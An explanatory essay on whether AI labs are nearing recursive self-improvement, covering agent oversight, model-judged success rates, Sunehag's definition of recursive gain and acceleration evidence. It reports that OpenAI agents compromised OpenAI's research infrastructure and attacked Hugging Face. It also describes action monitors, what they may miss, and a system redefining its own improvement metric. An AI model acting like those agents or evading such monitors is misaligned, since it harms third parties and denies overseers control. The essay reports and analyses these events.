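AI agents still need human help with longer tasks. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that its agents completed successfully. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of them.

### Models judging models

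AI systems also judge some of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But a Claude model decided which sessions were successes, and OpenAI also used an AI system to classify its agents' results. If the model doing the work and the model judging it misunderstand a request in the same way, the judging model will record a success.

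Claude also reviews each proposed change to Anthropic's code before it goes in. When the company tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviews help, but most of the bugs would still have got through.

Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and the agents also need watching. Raj reports that about 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes about 50 to people. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions both systems missed.

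Anthropic says it is least certain about what would happen if models completely took over the work of building new models. The rare faults in today's models might compound as each version built the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Or the models might be capable and trustworthy enough to find solutions that people have missed.

### Deciding whether to continue

People still decide whether to train, pause or release a model. For example, on 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it needed for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the same incident, after which OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

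On 7 August, OpenAI tightened the rules for its model Astra because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. According to OpenAI, increased use on other models made up about 85% of that decline.

Someone also has to notice a reason to stop. OpenAI acted because its agents had done something dramatic, but there would be no such signal if a successor had lost a little of some quality that nobody measures.

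### Asking Claude about its own design

Anthropic also asks existing Claude models to comment on Claude's constitution, a document used in training that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it does not fully understand what Claude is and said it expected parts of the document to look mistaken later. The company plans to keep revising the constitution and makes the final decisions about it.

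Anthropic does not regard Claude's agreement with the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it makes Claude likely to agree. Suppose Claude would endorse a sound passage 95% of the time and a flawed one 90% of the time. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the passage is sound by 95/90, or about 1.06. An objection multiplies the odds that it is flawed by 10/5, or 2. Anthropic should therefore pay most attention when Claude disagrees, although at these rates Claude won't disagree often.

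Claude can still tell its designers things they didn't know. It first learned from text by a vast number of people, many of whom think differently from Anthropic's staff, so it may point out something the staff left out that others have written about. But training on an earlier constitution may have taught it that certain questions don't matter. Anthropic could check for this by asking Claude and a model it had not trained on the constitution the same questions, and comparing their answers.

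### What would count as recursive improvement

A company can use models heavily in its research without achieving recursive self-improvement, which also requires each version to be better at making the next. Sunehag turns this into a test. A model and its successor show "positive recursive gain" if they meet two conditions:

1. The model helps to produce the successor, so that changing part of the model would change how the successor is produced.
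2. The successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and information.

Recursive improvement is a series of such gains, each from one version to the next.

The second condition measures each improvement relative to the version that made it. Suppose a model that scores 60 on some test needs 100 days of work to produce one that scores 70. If the new model can produce one that scores 80 in 90 days, that shows a gain, provided that going from 70 to 80 is as big an improvement as going from 60 to 70. Producing one that scores 72 in ten days wouldn't show a gain, because a smaller improvement should take less work.

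By their own accounts, both companies meet the first condition, but neither describes a direct test of the second. Anthropic's speed-up task comes closest, since later Claude models did much better on it. But every model started with the same code, which trained a different, much smaller system. A proper test would give an old model and a new one the same resources and ask each to improve itself by a given amount. For the largest models, that could mean paying for extra training runs just for the test.

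The result also depends on whose work we count. Sunehag counts human work, *h*, separately from machine work, *m*. If people can do at most *a* units a day and machines at most *b*, then

time needed ≥ max(h/a, m/b)

Suppose one version of a model needs 60 days of human work and 20 days of machine work, done at the same time, so it is ready in 60 days. Models then take over more of the research, and the next version needs 20 days from people and 40 from machines. It is ready sooner, in 40 days, even though the machine work has doubled. If the version after that needs 5 days from people and 80 from machines, it takes 80 days unless the company buys more computers.

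A series of gains also can't last indefinitely if every improvement is the same size and the models get no more information. Each gain must save at least one step of work, so if the first improvement takes 1,000 steps, the work can fall at most 999 times, to one step. A longer series needs larger improvements or more information from outside.

Sunehag's definition requires an evaluator that is outside the system and stays the same for the whole series. Otherwise a system could seem to improve by changing what counts as improvement. But even with a fixed evaluator, a company that scored its models only on programming could measure recursive gain ten times in a row while each version became slightly less honest.

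### Is progress speeding up?

Staff surveys are weak evidence that AI speeds up research. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had objected to a different survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the sample size and framing, among other things, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

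Even if researchers did produce four times as much, the models wouldn't necessarily improve four times as fast, because research also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the boost it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion, and its author guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough.

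In a simple model, multiplying the speed of research labour by *s* multiplies the speed of overall progress by s^α. Under Anthropic's estimate, 40^α = 2, so α is about 0.19, and a fourfold boost in labour speed makes progress about 1.3 times as fast (4^0.19). Under the author's guess, 5^α = 2, so α is about 0.43, and the same boost makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Test scores don't depend on what staff believe. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that the acceleration began in April 2024. Claude wrote no more than a few per cent of Anthropic's code at that time, so AI models doing research can hardly have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement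 learning.

Another measure, published by OpenAI, is how well its models predict text they were not trained on. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives an average error of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. If these errors are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

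In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to fall again. He takes this as further evidence of acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the error. In any case, the curve can't show whether people or models found the improvements.

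The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from a later METR investigation inside Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. This speed-up would come on top of the one in 2024, and it was larger than many people expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

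The estimate relies heavily on recent models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in speed. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives reasons the jump might be temporary or exaggerated. Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new class of larger models, so it may have benefited from a temporary increase in computing power. Anthropic may also have tuned its models more closely to its own tests than to outsiders' tests. But including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which makes a single jump less plausible.

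Anthropic's progress has therefore probably sped up since late 2025, and its models are probably part of the reason. That still falls short of recursive improvement. Sunehag cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that in many industries research effort has grown while each unit of effort achieves less. Models could let a company do so much more work that it advances faster for a while, even though each improvement takes more work than the last.

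METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of the report, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.
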